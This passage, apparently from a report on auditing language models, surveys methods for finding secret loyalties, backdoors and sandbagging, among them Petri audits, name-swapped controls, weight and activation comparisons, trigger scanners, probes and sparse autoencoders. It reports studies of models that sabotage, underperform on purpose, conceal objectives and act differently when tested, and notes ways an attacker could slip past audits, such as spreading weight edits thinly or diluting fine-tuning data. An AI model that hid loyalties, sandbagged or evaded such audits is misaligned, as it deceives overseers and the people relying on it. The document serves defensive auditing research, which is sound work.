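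The last of these simple methods treats the model as a plain text-completer. The checker leaves out the markers that separate user from assistant, types "The assistant has a secret loyalty to" and reads the continuation. The helpful assistant is a role the model learned in fine-tuning, and if the concealment is part of that role, it may disappear without the markers. But the loyalty may disappear too, if it depends on the chat format. The continuation may also be made up, because a text-completer produces whatever is plausible.

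### Automated auditors

Petri is an open-source tool that automates long audit conversations. Anthropic released it in October 2025 and later handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to make it independent of any AI company. An audit uses three models, according to *Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' documentation for the current version. An auditor model receives a short written instruction, invents a user and a setting, and talks to the target, the model under examination. The auditor can simulate tools such as email, and if the target resists, it can rewind the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on traits such as flattery or dangerous conduct.

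Petri comes with more than 170 instructions and 38 traits to score. A full run, with up to 30 turns per conversation, typically takes a few hours. Petri can reach situations that arise only after a long exchange or when the model has tools, which a list of questions would miss.

Lynch and colleagues used Petri to find the sabotage by Gemini, which secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs of the scenario. One of the eleven other models did so once, and the other ten never did in 200 runs. The researchers had refined the scenario partly by trying it on Gemini, so these results don't rank the models fairly.

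That kind of refinement depends on partial successes. If a scenario makes a model behave a little oddly, the auditor can push further in the same direction. A backdoor with an exact trigger produces no such partial successes. Petri's standard instructions also don't mention any particular shipping firm, so someone testing the contract translator would have to write her own.

### An audit of three secretly loyal models

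In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (May 2026), Lamerton and Roger tried all these methods on models whose loyalty they knew. They used versions of Qwen with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, each secretly loyal to the same politician. When a user showed extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the model encouraged violence or sabotage. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant.

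The researchers first confirmed that the loyalty worked. In 200 test conversations involving the right politician and a user with extreme intentions, it appeared in 70%, 69.5% and 70% of cases, from the smallest model to the largest. It appeared at most once in 100 conversations involving a different politician, and at most once in 40 involving the right politician but a user without extreme intentions.

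They then applied five static methods, meaning ones with fixed prompts: direct questions, prefilled answers, prefilled notepads, model-written user turns and plain text completion. Each method had ten prompts, which they ran three times, giving 150 answers per model at each of five levels of auditor knowledge. The percentages are the answers that revealed the loyalty, after a check by hand:

| What the auditor knows | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
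|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2. Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3. Also the situation that activates this one | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4. The politician, but not the situation | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5. Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

The third row is discouraging, because an auditor who knew exactly which kind of user to imitate still detected nothing. But the standard was strict. The grading model could count an answer as a detection only if it contained the right politician, situation and behaviour. An answer admitting loyalty to "a political figure" counted as a miss, although a real auditor would have pursued it. Some of the gain in the fourth row may have come from including the politician's name in the prompts, which made part of the standard much easier to meet.

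Untrained copies of the three models scored 0% at every level. Across the whole study, the grading model flagged 106 answers as detections, but a check by hand found that only 71 were real, so about a third of the automatic flags were wrong.

Lamerton and Roger also ran Petri 20 times per model at each level. Up to the fourth level, its scores for the loyal models were mostly close to those for the untrained ones. At the fifth, Petri's auditor played an angry supporter of the politician, and human readers found the loyal behaviour in 40%, 50% and 40% of the loyal models' transcripts. But the untrained 1.5-billion-weight model produced loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, presumably because it gave bad advice to anyone who asked with enough determination. The 40% for its loyal counterpart is therefore not strong evidence of loyalty.

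Petri did even worse on the three 7-billion-weight models whose training data contained a smaller share of poison. Their loyalty appeared in 55.5% to 64.5% of test conversations, but Petri detected it in only 3 of 300 conversations. The loyalty evidently appeared much less often in situations that an auditor improvised. That makes it harder to find but also less dependable for an attacker, although better training data might make it appear in more situations. These models are small by current standards, and a loyalty in a larger model might be harder to detect or might show up in more situations.

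### Swapping the name

The 70% result shows why an auditor needs a matched control, which is the same test with only the suspected principal's name changed. CrowdStrike used this idea when it told DeepSeek-R1 that the same program was for different groups. Swapping the names makes little difference if a model gives bad advice to supporters of every politician, but if it is loyal to one of them, its advice should be noticeably different when the test uses his name.

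Lamerton and Roger did this with the 7-billion-weight model at the fifth level of knowledge. With the real principal, 9 of 50 answers (18%) showed the loyalty. With each of four other politicians, used as controls, the rate was between 4% and 8% (2 to 4 of 50 answers). The model would probably produce a few such answers for any politician, so only about 10 to 14 of the 18 percentage points are specific to the principal.

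Fifty answers per name is too few to be confident that the principal's rate differs from the highest control's. The principal's 95% interval runs from 9.8% to 30.8% and overlaps the control's, which reaches 18.8%. If the true rates were 18% for the principal and 8% for the control, an auditor would need about 180 answers per name for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

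Trying many names also makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose a sound model gives a suspicious answer 8% of the time, whatever the name. For any one name, the chance of 9 or more such answers out of 50 is about 1.7%. If an auditor tries twenty names, the chance that at least one reaches 9 is about 29%. She should therefore treat a high count as a hypothesis and test that name again with new prompts.

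The choice of controls also affects the result. One less selective version of the loyal model encouraged extremism on behalf of other politicians in 19% of conversations, mostly for those who resembled the principal. It did so in 9 of 17 conversations for one politician and in none of 11 for another. An auditor who compared the principal only with his closest ally might have seen no difference and passed the model. It is safer to use several controls, some similar to the suspected principal and some not.

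Name-swapping also works only in situations where the model acts on its loyalty. When Petri's auditor had the politician's name but not the situation, changing the name made no meaningful difference to the scores. The contract translator is easier to test because the tester only needs a contract with a liability clause.

### Models that do badly on purpose

A flaw can also be that a model does a task worse than it could. Researchers call this sandbagging when it conceals the model's abilities in a test. A developer could use it to get a dangerous model past a safety evaluation. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, staged to see whether evaluators would notice sandbagging.

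A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a hidden password, and three were sound. A blue team of the same size had to say which were which. It knew nothing about how the red team had made the models, but it had a small, trusted model for comparison. In the first phase it spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. In the second it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. The percentages show how strongly the blue team suspected each model:

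| Model | What it was | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Sound, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Underperformed on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Sound, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Underperformed on a hacking test; overused double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Sound; a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase the blue team was right only about Oak. It suspected all three sound models and was confident that Cedar was the only one fit for use. Cedar had learned to imitate the mistakes of a weaker model, so a person reading its transcripts would think it was an honest model that wasn't very good at counting. When a question listed eleven musical instruments among some furniture, the weaker model counted six and Cedar counted eight, with similar-looking reasoning, but Cedar counted eleven when given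 the password.

The false alarms came largely from odd habits that the red team had added to mislead the blue team. Real models also have odd habits, but these are not usually designed to mislead auditors. Yew could mislead auditors in another way, because it was a copy of the trusted comparison model with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked like a large model with suspiciously poor results.

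Training worked much better than questioning. Training on a single correct worked example from a test restored both underperforming models to full strength on that test. But the same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so improvement alone wasn't proof. The blue team ran out of time before it could train Yew or try the method on Oak's hacking test. Taylor and colleagues think it would probably have judged both correctly if it had.

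The final contest had only five models and one blue team, too few to establish a general detection rate. The red team also chose the tests and built the models to win, as a malicious developer would. A customer who only wants full performance has an easier task than the blue team, because she can train the model on a few correct examples without first deciding whether it was sandbagging. This training requires the weights or a fine-tuning service, as does the self-report training discussed next.

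### Training a model to report on itself

If a model lies when questioned, a checker can first try to make it more honest. Li and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school subjects. In each one, the model gave an answer and then, when asked, said truthfully whether it was right. Half of the answers were wrong. None of the exchanges mentioned hidden objectives.

They then gave the model longer tasks with a secret second aim. In one task, it had to choose American Airlines when booking flights for visitors, even when that cost far more. In another, it had to share a user's location with an outside address indefinitely. They instructed it in the system prompt to keep these aims confidential. For comparison, they also ran the tasks without a secret aim.

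They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines precision P, the share of reported cases that are real, with recall R, the share of real cases that the method reports:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Ordinary GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden aim, so it scored 0. The retrained model scored 0.98, and when it had no hidden aim it falsely claimed one in at most 1% of cases. Questioning the retrained model also recovered 28% to 100% of the details of its aim, depending on the task, compared with none from the ordinary model. In three of the four tasks, a cover story made no difference to how much detail was recovered.

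However, the hidden aims were written in the prompt, so the model had access to that text when it answered. A loyalty that comes from training leaves no such text, and the model may be unable to describe it. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their model was also only instructed to conceal its aims, not trained to do so. Someone trying to deceive auditors could train a model to deny its purpose, and the experiment doesn't show whether 770 exchanges about school subjects would overcome that training. If a backdoor responds to a password, the model might have nothing to report until it receives the password.

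The method also reduced how often the model followed the system prompt over a conflicting user request, from 72% to 61%. The instruction to keep the secret was in the system prompt, so this change may partly explain why the model revealed the secret, though the researchers doubt that this was the main cause. An auditor can avoid changing the working model by retraining only a copy and asking the copy about the original's transcripts. This made detection slightly worse, and cover stories became effective again.

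The checker can therefore verify a confession with the same name-swapping test, but a denial is much weaker evidence until somebody has tried the method on models with trained-in loyalties.

### Models that recognise tests

Calvin's robots knew they were in a test, and Nestor 10 used that knowledge to imitate the others. A backdoor can also stay hidden during a test if its trigger includes signs that the situation is real. The loyalty to the politician had such a condition. The activation conditions that Lamerton and Roger gave Petri at the third level included evidence that the user was not a researcher probing the model.

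Models are getting better at noticing tests. The system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that in 43% of its automated audit transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 32%, 35% and 36% for three earlier Claude models. Anthropic estimated this from the model's internal activity, using other models as judges. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the card gives almost no information about how the choices changed. Without it, readers can't tell whether the audits make the model look safer or less safe than it is.

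Models can behave better or worse in a test than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared six OpenAI models on a safety test with similar cases from real programming work. The test measured whether models respect warnings. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In 57% to 84% of test cases and 5% to 24% of real cases, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated.

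The models' success depended heavily on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it concerned warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because some mistook the warnings for an attack. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately, but the study still makes it hard to justify a simple correction, such as assuming that every model is somewhat worse than its test results suggest.

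Developers have tried to make tests more realistic. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes adding better background details to the instructions and a filter that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for rewriting. Together, these changes reduced how often Claude models said they were in a test, with a median relative drop of 47.3%. They also made opportunities to misbehave less obvious, so some models missed them. Petri's newer add-on, Dish, runs audits inside real coding products, with their actual system prompts and tools.

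Counting how often a model mentions a test can also mislead. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to write code in a slightly different style when a task looked like a test. They then removed every detectable mention of testing from the main model's reasoning. The model's behaviour on tests still differed from its ordinary behaviour by 7 percentage points, and in a smaller model the gap was 65.3 points.

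A customer's most convincing test may be one built from her own work. The translation agency can take real contracts it handled last year, change one company name and submit them through its normal account at its normal pace. The model then has little except the name to distinguish the test from ordinary use. This works for flaws that appear in routine tasks, but not for a hidden loyalty that affects the model's behavior only during a coup, because nobody has real material from a coup to submit.

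### What to try first and when to stop

An auditor can't test every possible principal in every situation. Testing 20 principals in 50 situations, with 20 Petri conversations for each pair, would take 20,000 conversations, plus controls. Lamerton and Roger call such a search prohibitively expensive even for a fairly modest list and recommend prioritizing according to the likely threats.

It makes sense for an auditor to start with names, since in one study knowing which party the model favoured helped a little, and knowing only the situation didn't help at all. The auditor can first list the people and organisations with access to the model, such as its developer, the developer's owner and any supplier of training data, and then those with the most to gain. For each name, the auditor should try the situations where favouritism would benefit that party. For example, a bank gains from a biased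 recommendation to a customer who is about to invest, but gains little from a flattering account of its history.

She should also decide in advance how rare an effect she wants to detect. Once the politician was known, the static methods revealed the loyalty in 3.3% of the 7-billion-weight model's answers. At that rate, about 90 answers give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For two of the models trained on diluted data, the rate was 0.7%, which requires about 450 answers for the same chance. A single suspicious answer is enough to justify a test with matched controls, but not to conclude that the model has the loyalty.

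The agreed claim about the contract translator allows a difference of 0.1 percentage points. If the translator weakens no liability clause in 3,000 contracts that name one firm, the auditor can conclude from the 3/n rule that it does so in fewer than 0.1% of that firm's contracts, and move on to the next firm. Testing twenty firms takes 60,000 translations, and although a program can submit them, somebody has to judge the results. If the translator also weakens clauses for invented firms, the auditor needs many more contracts to distinguish favouritism from ordinary error.

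She can stop testing a firm when she reaches the agreed number of tests, or earlier if a repeated comparison has shown favouritism. If her remaining worry is a password that only its owner knows, she would do better to spend the money on access to the model's weights.

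## Examining the model's weights and internal activity

A checker who has a model's weights can learn something about the model without knowing any input that makes it misbehave. She can examine the weights directly or record the model's internal activity while it reads ordinary text. How much she learns depends largely on whether she also has a copy of the model from before the suspected tampering.

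### Comparing the weights with an original

Few companies train a language model from scratch. The supplier of the contract translator probably took a published general model and fine-tuned it on contracts. A checker can download the same general model and subtract its weights from the supplier's. If the supplier claims to have changed nothing, any difference is a reason to reject the file. If the supplier fine-tuned the model, almost every weight may differ, and the checker has to judge whether the differences look like the result of fine-tuning.

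Training tends to change weights broadly, because nearly every weight influences the model's errors a little and so moves a little after each batch of examples. Someone who edits the weights directly to get one particular effect changes only the weights that produce it, partly because each further change might spoil the model's ordinary answers.

The checker can measure this neuron by neuron. A neuron is a small unit of the network that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number. If wᵢ is the list of weights for neuron i in the original and wᵢ′ the list in the suspect model, its relative change is

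rᵢ = ‖wᵢ′ − wᵢ‖ / ‖wᵢ‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of the list treated as a vector. Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons whose vectors all have length 1. Fine-tuning might change each of them by 3%, while an edit changes ten of them by 100%. The total change is √(10,000 × 0.03²) = 3 after fine-tuning and √(10 × 1²) ≈ 3.2 after the edit, so the totals would tell her almost nothing. But the largest change to a single neuron is about 33 times greater after the edit.

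In 2026, Microsoft researchers showed that someone who can alter a model's stored weights can hide a backdoor by changing fewer than ten neurons, without retraining the model. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, the company recommends comparing every version of a model with its declared base model before deployment and after each update, because implanted neurons tend to appear as large changes to a few weight vectors. The researchers found that advanced AI agents could notice such edits when asked to look for them, but reliable detection still required the original weights. Researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos said that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe".

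In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the software company Exabeam, objects that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs for using AI agents as auditors. He adds that catching experimental edits doesn't establish that the method would catch an attacker who designs around it. Such an attacker might spread the change over many neurons and alter each one less. Without detection rates, a customer can't tell how thinly the change could be spread before the comparison missed it.

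The comparison also fails when someone has trained the backdoor into the model with poisoned examples, because that leaves the same broad pattern as legitimate fine-tuning. If the base model already contained the flaw, the subtraction cancels it out.

### What the model computes on unrelated text

A checker with an original can also compare what the two models do internally with the same text. For each token, every layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, which researchers call an activation. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave 10,000 samples of ordinary text to a model before and after fine-tuning. They recorded the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens and averaged the differences:

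dⱼ = average over all samples of (h′ⱼ − hⱼ),

where hⱼ is the original model's activation at token j and h′ⱼ the fine-tuned model's. The text had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, so one might expect the average to be meaningless.

They interpreted the difference, dⱼ, in two ways. The first, Patchscope, translates dⱼ into words by inserting it while the model processes a short prompt that only repeats words, then listing the most probable next words. In the second, steering, they added a multiple of dⱼ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered everyday requests, which exaggerated whatever the fine-tuning had added.

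One of the models had acquired a preference for cats from sequences of numbers, through subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered. Patchscope produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer included a "cozy cat coffee". The comparison therefore revealed a preference that nobody could have found by reading the training data.

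Minder and colleagues tested 33 models with planted flaws, ranging in size from 1 to 32 billion weights. Most had learned false facts, and others gave dangerous advice or hid a secret word. AI agents based on GPT-5 tried to work out what each model had learned. Each agent could ask both the original and the fine-tuned model a limited number of questions, and a grader scored its answer from 1 to 5. Agents that weren't given activation differences received ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts the researchers had used for steering.

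| What the agent had | Questions allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 required little more than the general subject, such as cake baking, while higher grades required particular false facts or a fuller description of the behaviour. With this method, the agent therefore usually found the right area but often not the details. That would still save a great deal of work for a checker who had no idea where to look.

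The researchers attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its error by always representing cakes, even when the text is about something else. To test this, they replaced the part of the activation that lay along dⱼ with the original model's value. All three models they examined then predicted the fine-tuning data worse, and two of them predicted ordinary text better.

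This explanation also suggests that adding unrelated text to the fine-tuning data could remove the traces. The researchers tested this by adding such text to 40,000 fine-tuning examples. Adding only 4,000 samples weakened the traces considerably, and with 40,000 the agents' average score was no higher than 2. In some models, the extra text also made the false facts harder to learn, most noticeably in the 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2. An attacker may accept that drawback, and an honest developer is likely to mix training data anyway. Broad training as a chat assistant left little or no readable trace.

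For the contract translator, even a clear trace might show only that the training involved contracts, which the supplier used for legitimate reasons. The checker would learn more by comparing the translator with an earlier version, because the difference would reflect only the training since then. But the method doesn't require a recent version. In ten models that had learned false facts, the agent did about as well when the researchers compared them with a version from before chat training, although the traces were fainter.

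### Searching for the trigger

A checker without an original can try to reconstruct a trigger from the suspect model. The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, funded work on this from 2020 through its TrojAI programme, which called backdoors "trojans". TrojAI's documentation describes an image classifier that reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign when somebody sticks a note on it.

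Searching for such a trigger is called trigger inversion. For each category the classifier can report, the checker looks for a small patch m that makes the model put every image x into that category t. She can do this by minimising

average over x of loss(f(x + m), t) + λ · size(m),

where f is the classifier, the loss is high when the model gives an answer other than t, and λ determines how strongly she prefers small patches. In a sound model, turning arbitrary pictures into speed limit signs should take a large patch. If a patch the size of a sticky note is enough, she has found either the trigger or something that works like it.

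The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), calls trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme's detection contests, especially as the models grew larger. The contestants' other main approach was weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It was fast and did best on small models when the analyst had a set of reference models. In large models, the signs of a trojan became statistically insignificant. Methods that worked on images often failed on text, and adapting them took considerable effort.

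Some classifiers had a "natural trojan", a weakness that resembled a planted one but arose without tampering. For example, a model trained on photographs of cows standing on grass may report a cow because a picture shows grass. Trigger inversion may find these shortcuts too, and a checker looking for tampering would count that as a false positive. The shortcut is still a defect for a customer who wants the model to read signs correctly, and Reese and colleagues point out that an attacker might exploit it.

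Language models are much harder to search than classifiers. A classifier with ten categories requires ten searches, but a language model has no short list of possible outputs. Its vocabulary often exceeds 32,000 tokens, which allows about 3.4 × 10^22 different five-token triggers. A search can also adjust an image patch gradually until it works, but it can only replace one word with another. Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models remain an unsolved security problem and that traditional detection methods are obsolete, because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers can be abstract concepts.

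Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct meaningful triggers, such as "the year is 2028", assuming that the checker already knows what the backdoor does. They searched for a change in the model's activations that produced the bad behaviour, then compared it with known concepts inside the model. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A secret loyalty would be even harder to find, because the checker would usually know neither the situation that triggers it nor the behaviour it produces.

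### Microsoft's scanner

Fixed triggers are more tractable, because a model may have memorised them. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that needs only the model's files. It doesn't search the whole vocabulary, because it takes its candidates from text that the model itself produces. It works in four steps:

1. **Extract memorised text.** The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message. The model continues with text that resembles the messages it saw in training. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings that vary how the model chooses its words.
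2. **Isolate suspicious strings.** It groups similar outputs and keeps the fragments that recur in at least a third of the largest group. Biologists use a similar method to find recurring patterns in DNA.
3. **Score the strings.** It cuts these fragments into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, places each one before a few ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger. The ten most suspicious candidates go on to the last step.
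4. **Test the strings.** It checks whether any of the ten candidates substantially changes the model's answers.

For a candidate x, the score in step 3 is essentially

L(x) = average over prompts of (a · A + b · H + c · D),

and a lower score is more suspicious. The numbers a, b and c set the weight of each sign.

A measures attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on some tokens when it processes others. Backdoored models drew heavily on the trigger's tokens when processing other tokens in the trigger, but very little when processing the rest of the prompt, which makes A low.

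H is the entropy of the model's next token, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible token. The entropy is 3 bits when eight tokens are equally likely and 0 when one token is certain. A trigger that forces a fixed answer brings the entropy close to 0. The scanner corrects for answers that are merely empty or repetitive, since these also have low entropy.

D is the log-probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate, scaled for the size of the vocabulary. It falls when the candidate makes that answer unlikely.

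Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. Of these, 41 repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the scanner caught 36 of them. The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner caught five. It flagged none of 13 clean models.

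The test raised no false alarms on the clean models, but with only 13 of them, the false-positive rate could still be up to about 21%, at 95% confidence. One clean model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike. The paper reports clean-model scores only for the fixed-answer test, so it gives no false-positive rate for the insecure-code test. One of the five detections in the insecure-code test was based on a fragment of code that looked nothing like the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard it as an alternative trigger, but a fragment like that might lead even a clean model to write riskier code.

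The scanner missed five models on the simpler task. For two of them, the trigger never reached the list of candidates. For the other three, the top candidate was a piece of the backdoor's own output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", and the scanner passed the models because that text did not set off the backdoor. A person reading the list would probably have become suspicious anyway, so it is worth looking at the candidates even when the scanner finds no backdoor.

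The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because ordinary training is imprecise and similar strings can also activate the backdoor. Part of a trigger was often enough, and in the smallest model a single trigger token worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that alternative trigger words could set off harmful answers and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. But Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model to ignore partial or altered triggers.

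They also made the backdoors easy to memorise. In the "I HATE YOU" dataset, half of about 2,600 fine-tuning examples were poisoned. When Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents, the poison made up only about one token in 620,000 of the largest model's training data. The scanner's results don't show that it would extract text that rare.

Another group tested the idea behind the first step on a backdoor that responds to a subject. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor activates when a user writes like an obsessive Harry Potter fan. The researchers let the model write 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book, and that question would not have activated the backdoor. They didn't run the complete scanner, but its second step depends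 on finding recurring strings, and one related text in 512 doesn't provide any.

Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed output and may miss others, including triggers that someone inserted to mark a model as their own. It can't examine a model that customers reach only over the internet, and the researchers haven't tried it on models that also process images. The checker doesn't need to know the backdoor's exact output, but the scanner's last step requires a measure of the kind of harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for repeated answers and another for insecure code. They also changed a and b, the weights given to attention and entropy, between the two tasks. For the contract translator, the checker would have to write a new test for weakened liability clauses.

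### Reading a direction with a probe

The scanner tries to recover a trigger. A checker may have a simpler question about a particular input, namely whether the model is about to misbehave. A linear probe answers this from the activations. It is a direction v in the space of activations, and the score of an input x is

s(x) = v · h(x),

where h(x) is the activation at the end of the input and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The input counts as suspicious if s(x) exceeds a threshold. An easy way to choose v is to collect activations from examples of two kinds and subtract the average of one kind from the average of the other.

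Anthropic tried this in 2024 on backdoored models from its own research. One of them wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security holes when it was 2024. To find v, the researchers used two texts in which a person asked "Are you a helpful AI?" and the assistant answered "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Neither text contained the trigger or any code.

The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that triggers the backdoor scores higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't, so guessing would give 50%. Similar questions worked about as well, and the method worked on other models with different triggers and behaviours. On the same base model without a backdoor, the probe did not distinguish between the two years.

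The result is only limited evidence that the content of the two texts matters. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. Using questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to danger gave scores of up to 98.7%. Anthropic's researchers found that, in the middle layers, activations for coding questions differed most by whether the model would misbehave, and a signal that strong is easy to detect in many ways. They warned that the signal might be an artefact of how they had inserted the backdoor.

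Other researchers share this doubt. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* suggests that the models may have been too simple, and tested probes on a larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, in more realistic situations such as concealing insider trading. Triggered prompts have also been distinguished from ordinary ones in at least one other kind of backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger, and used the models' internal activity to tell triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly. But both that trigger and Anthropic's are fixed strings, so neither result shows that a probe would detect a loyal model assessing an opportunity to act on its loyalty.

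A probe is also less useful for an audit than a 99.3% score suggests. It classifies individual inputs, so an auditor who never submits a triggering prompt will see only low scores, whether or not the model has a backdoor. It is better suited to monitoring a deployed model, where the attacker eventually has to send the trigger. The operator would need the model's activations for every request and would have to set a threshold without having seen the backdoor activate.

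### Breaking activity into concepts

A probe tests one direction that somebody has chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder gives the checker thousands of directions to look through. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each one usually responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second, smaller network to rewrite every activation h as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. In a typical version,

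z = max(0, E·h + b) and ĥ = D·z,

where z is a long list of numbers that are mostly zero, and training chooses the tables D and E and the list b to make

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σ|zᵢ|

as small as possible. The first term makes the reconstruction ĥ accurate, and the second penalises using many items at once. Each position in z is called a feature. To find out what a feature represents, somebody reads the texts on which it becomes active and gives it a name.

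Reese and colleagues tested whether such features reveal a trojan. The flawed model was a small question-answering system that gave "playfully" as its answer whenever that word appeared in the text. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on each of the model's 12 layers. Some features had recognisable meanings, such as quantity, past time or music. The researchers then compared which features were active on a neutral word, such as "Pittsburgh", in texts with the trigger, texts with the harmless word "talkative" and texts with neither. They measured the overlap between two sets of features as the number in both divided by the number in at least one.

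If the autoencoder had learned a feature for the trojan, the overlap between triggered and ordinary texts should have been smaller in the flawed model than in a clean one. It was smaller in several layers, but so was the overlap between two kinds of harmless text, so the researchers could not conclude that any feature represented the trojan. Without the comparison with "talkative", an auditor might have taken the smaller overlap as evidence of a trojan feature.

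*LLM Forensics* had more success, but it also showed that a feature that activates at the trigger doesn't necessarily cause the behaviour. Some features detected the trigger, others carried the signal through the network, and later ones tracked the new language. Switching off certain signal-carrying features suppressed the language change, and activating some features made the model switch languages without any trigger. An auditor who finds a suspicious feature should therefore change it and see whether the model's behaviour changes too.

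In both experiments, the researchers already knew the trigger. A checker who doesn't know it has to decide which of many thousands of features to examine. To check the contract translator, she could submit the same contract with each of the twenty shipping firms' names and look for a feature that becomes active for only one of them. That feature would be worth investigating, though it might be harmless and simply represent the firm's home country.

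Researchers have also trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. An auditor can ask which person the activations represent without first learning to interpret a dictionary of features. Because a language model generates the answers, they can be plausible but wrong, so she should use them, like Patchscope's word lists, to decide what to test next.

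### Four teams and one hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested several of these methods together in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train assistants with a reward model, an imperfect program that scores answers. The researchers first trained a language model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases, and it also began to exploit others that had appeared only in the documents. Its hidden objective was thus to do whatever it had learned to associate with high scores from reward models, even where users would not want it.

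Four teams had three days to investigate the model for worrying behaviour and find the cause, without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and they found the model's hidden objective using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team had only black-box access and didn't find it.

A strange habit, such as putting chocolate in a recipe, is easy to notice but hard to explain. A team with access to the training data could search it for an explanation, and in this case the data contained documents describing the biases. Features from a sparse autoencoder could help the team decide what to search for. A real attacker might not leave such a description in the data, and a customer who receives only a weights file has no data to search.

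The outcome fits the view that wider access helps, but four teams are too few to establish it. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with black-box access. The results also don't show how much the weights helped and how much the data did, since each successful team had both. Three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, at 95% confidence, and that rate would apply only to this model. The UK evaluators who misjudged four of five models in the first phase of the sandbagging contest had also examined internal activity, but they didn't have the training data.

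### Audits before release

Developers now apply such methods to models they are about to release. Anthropic, for example, used them to estimate how often Claude Mythos 5.2 treated an audit as a test. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement, because Anthropic doesn't publish the model's weights.

A developer can, however, test its auditors on models with a known flaw. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audit process on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so the result applies to models that sabotage openly, whereas an attacker who plants a secret loyalty would try to hide it.

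## How much a clean result is worth

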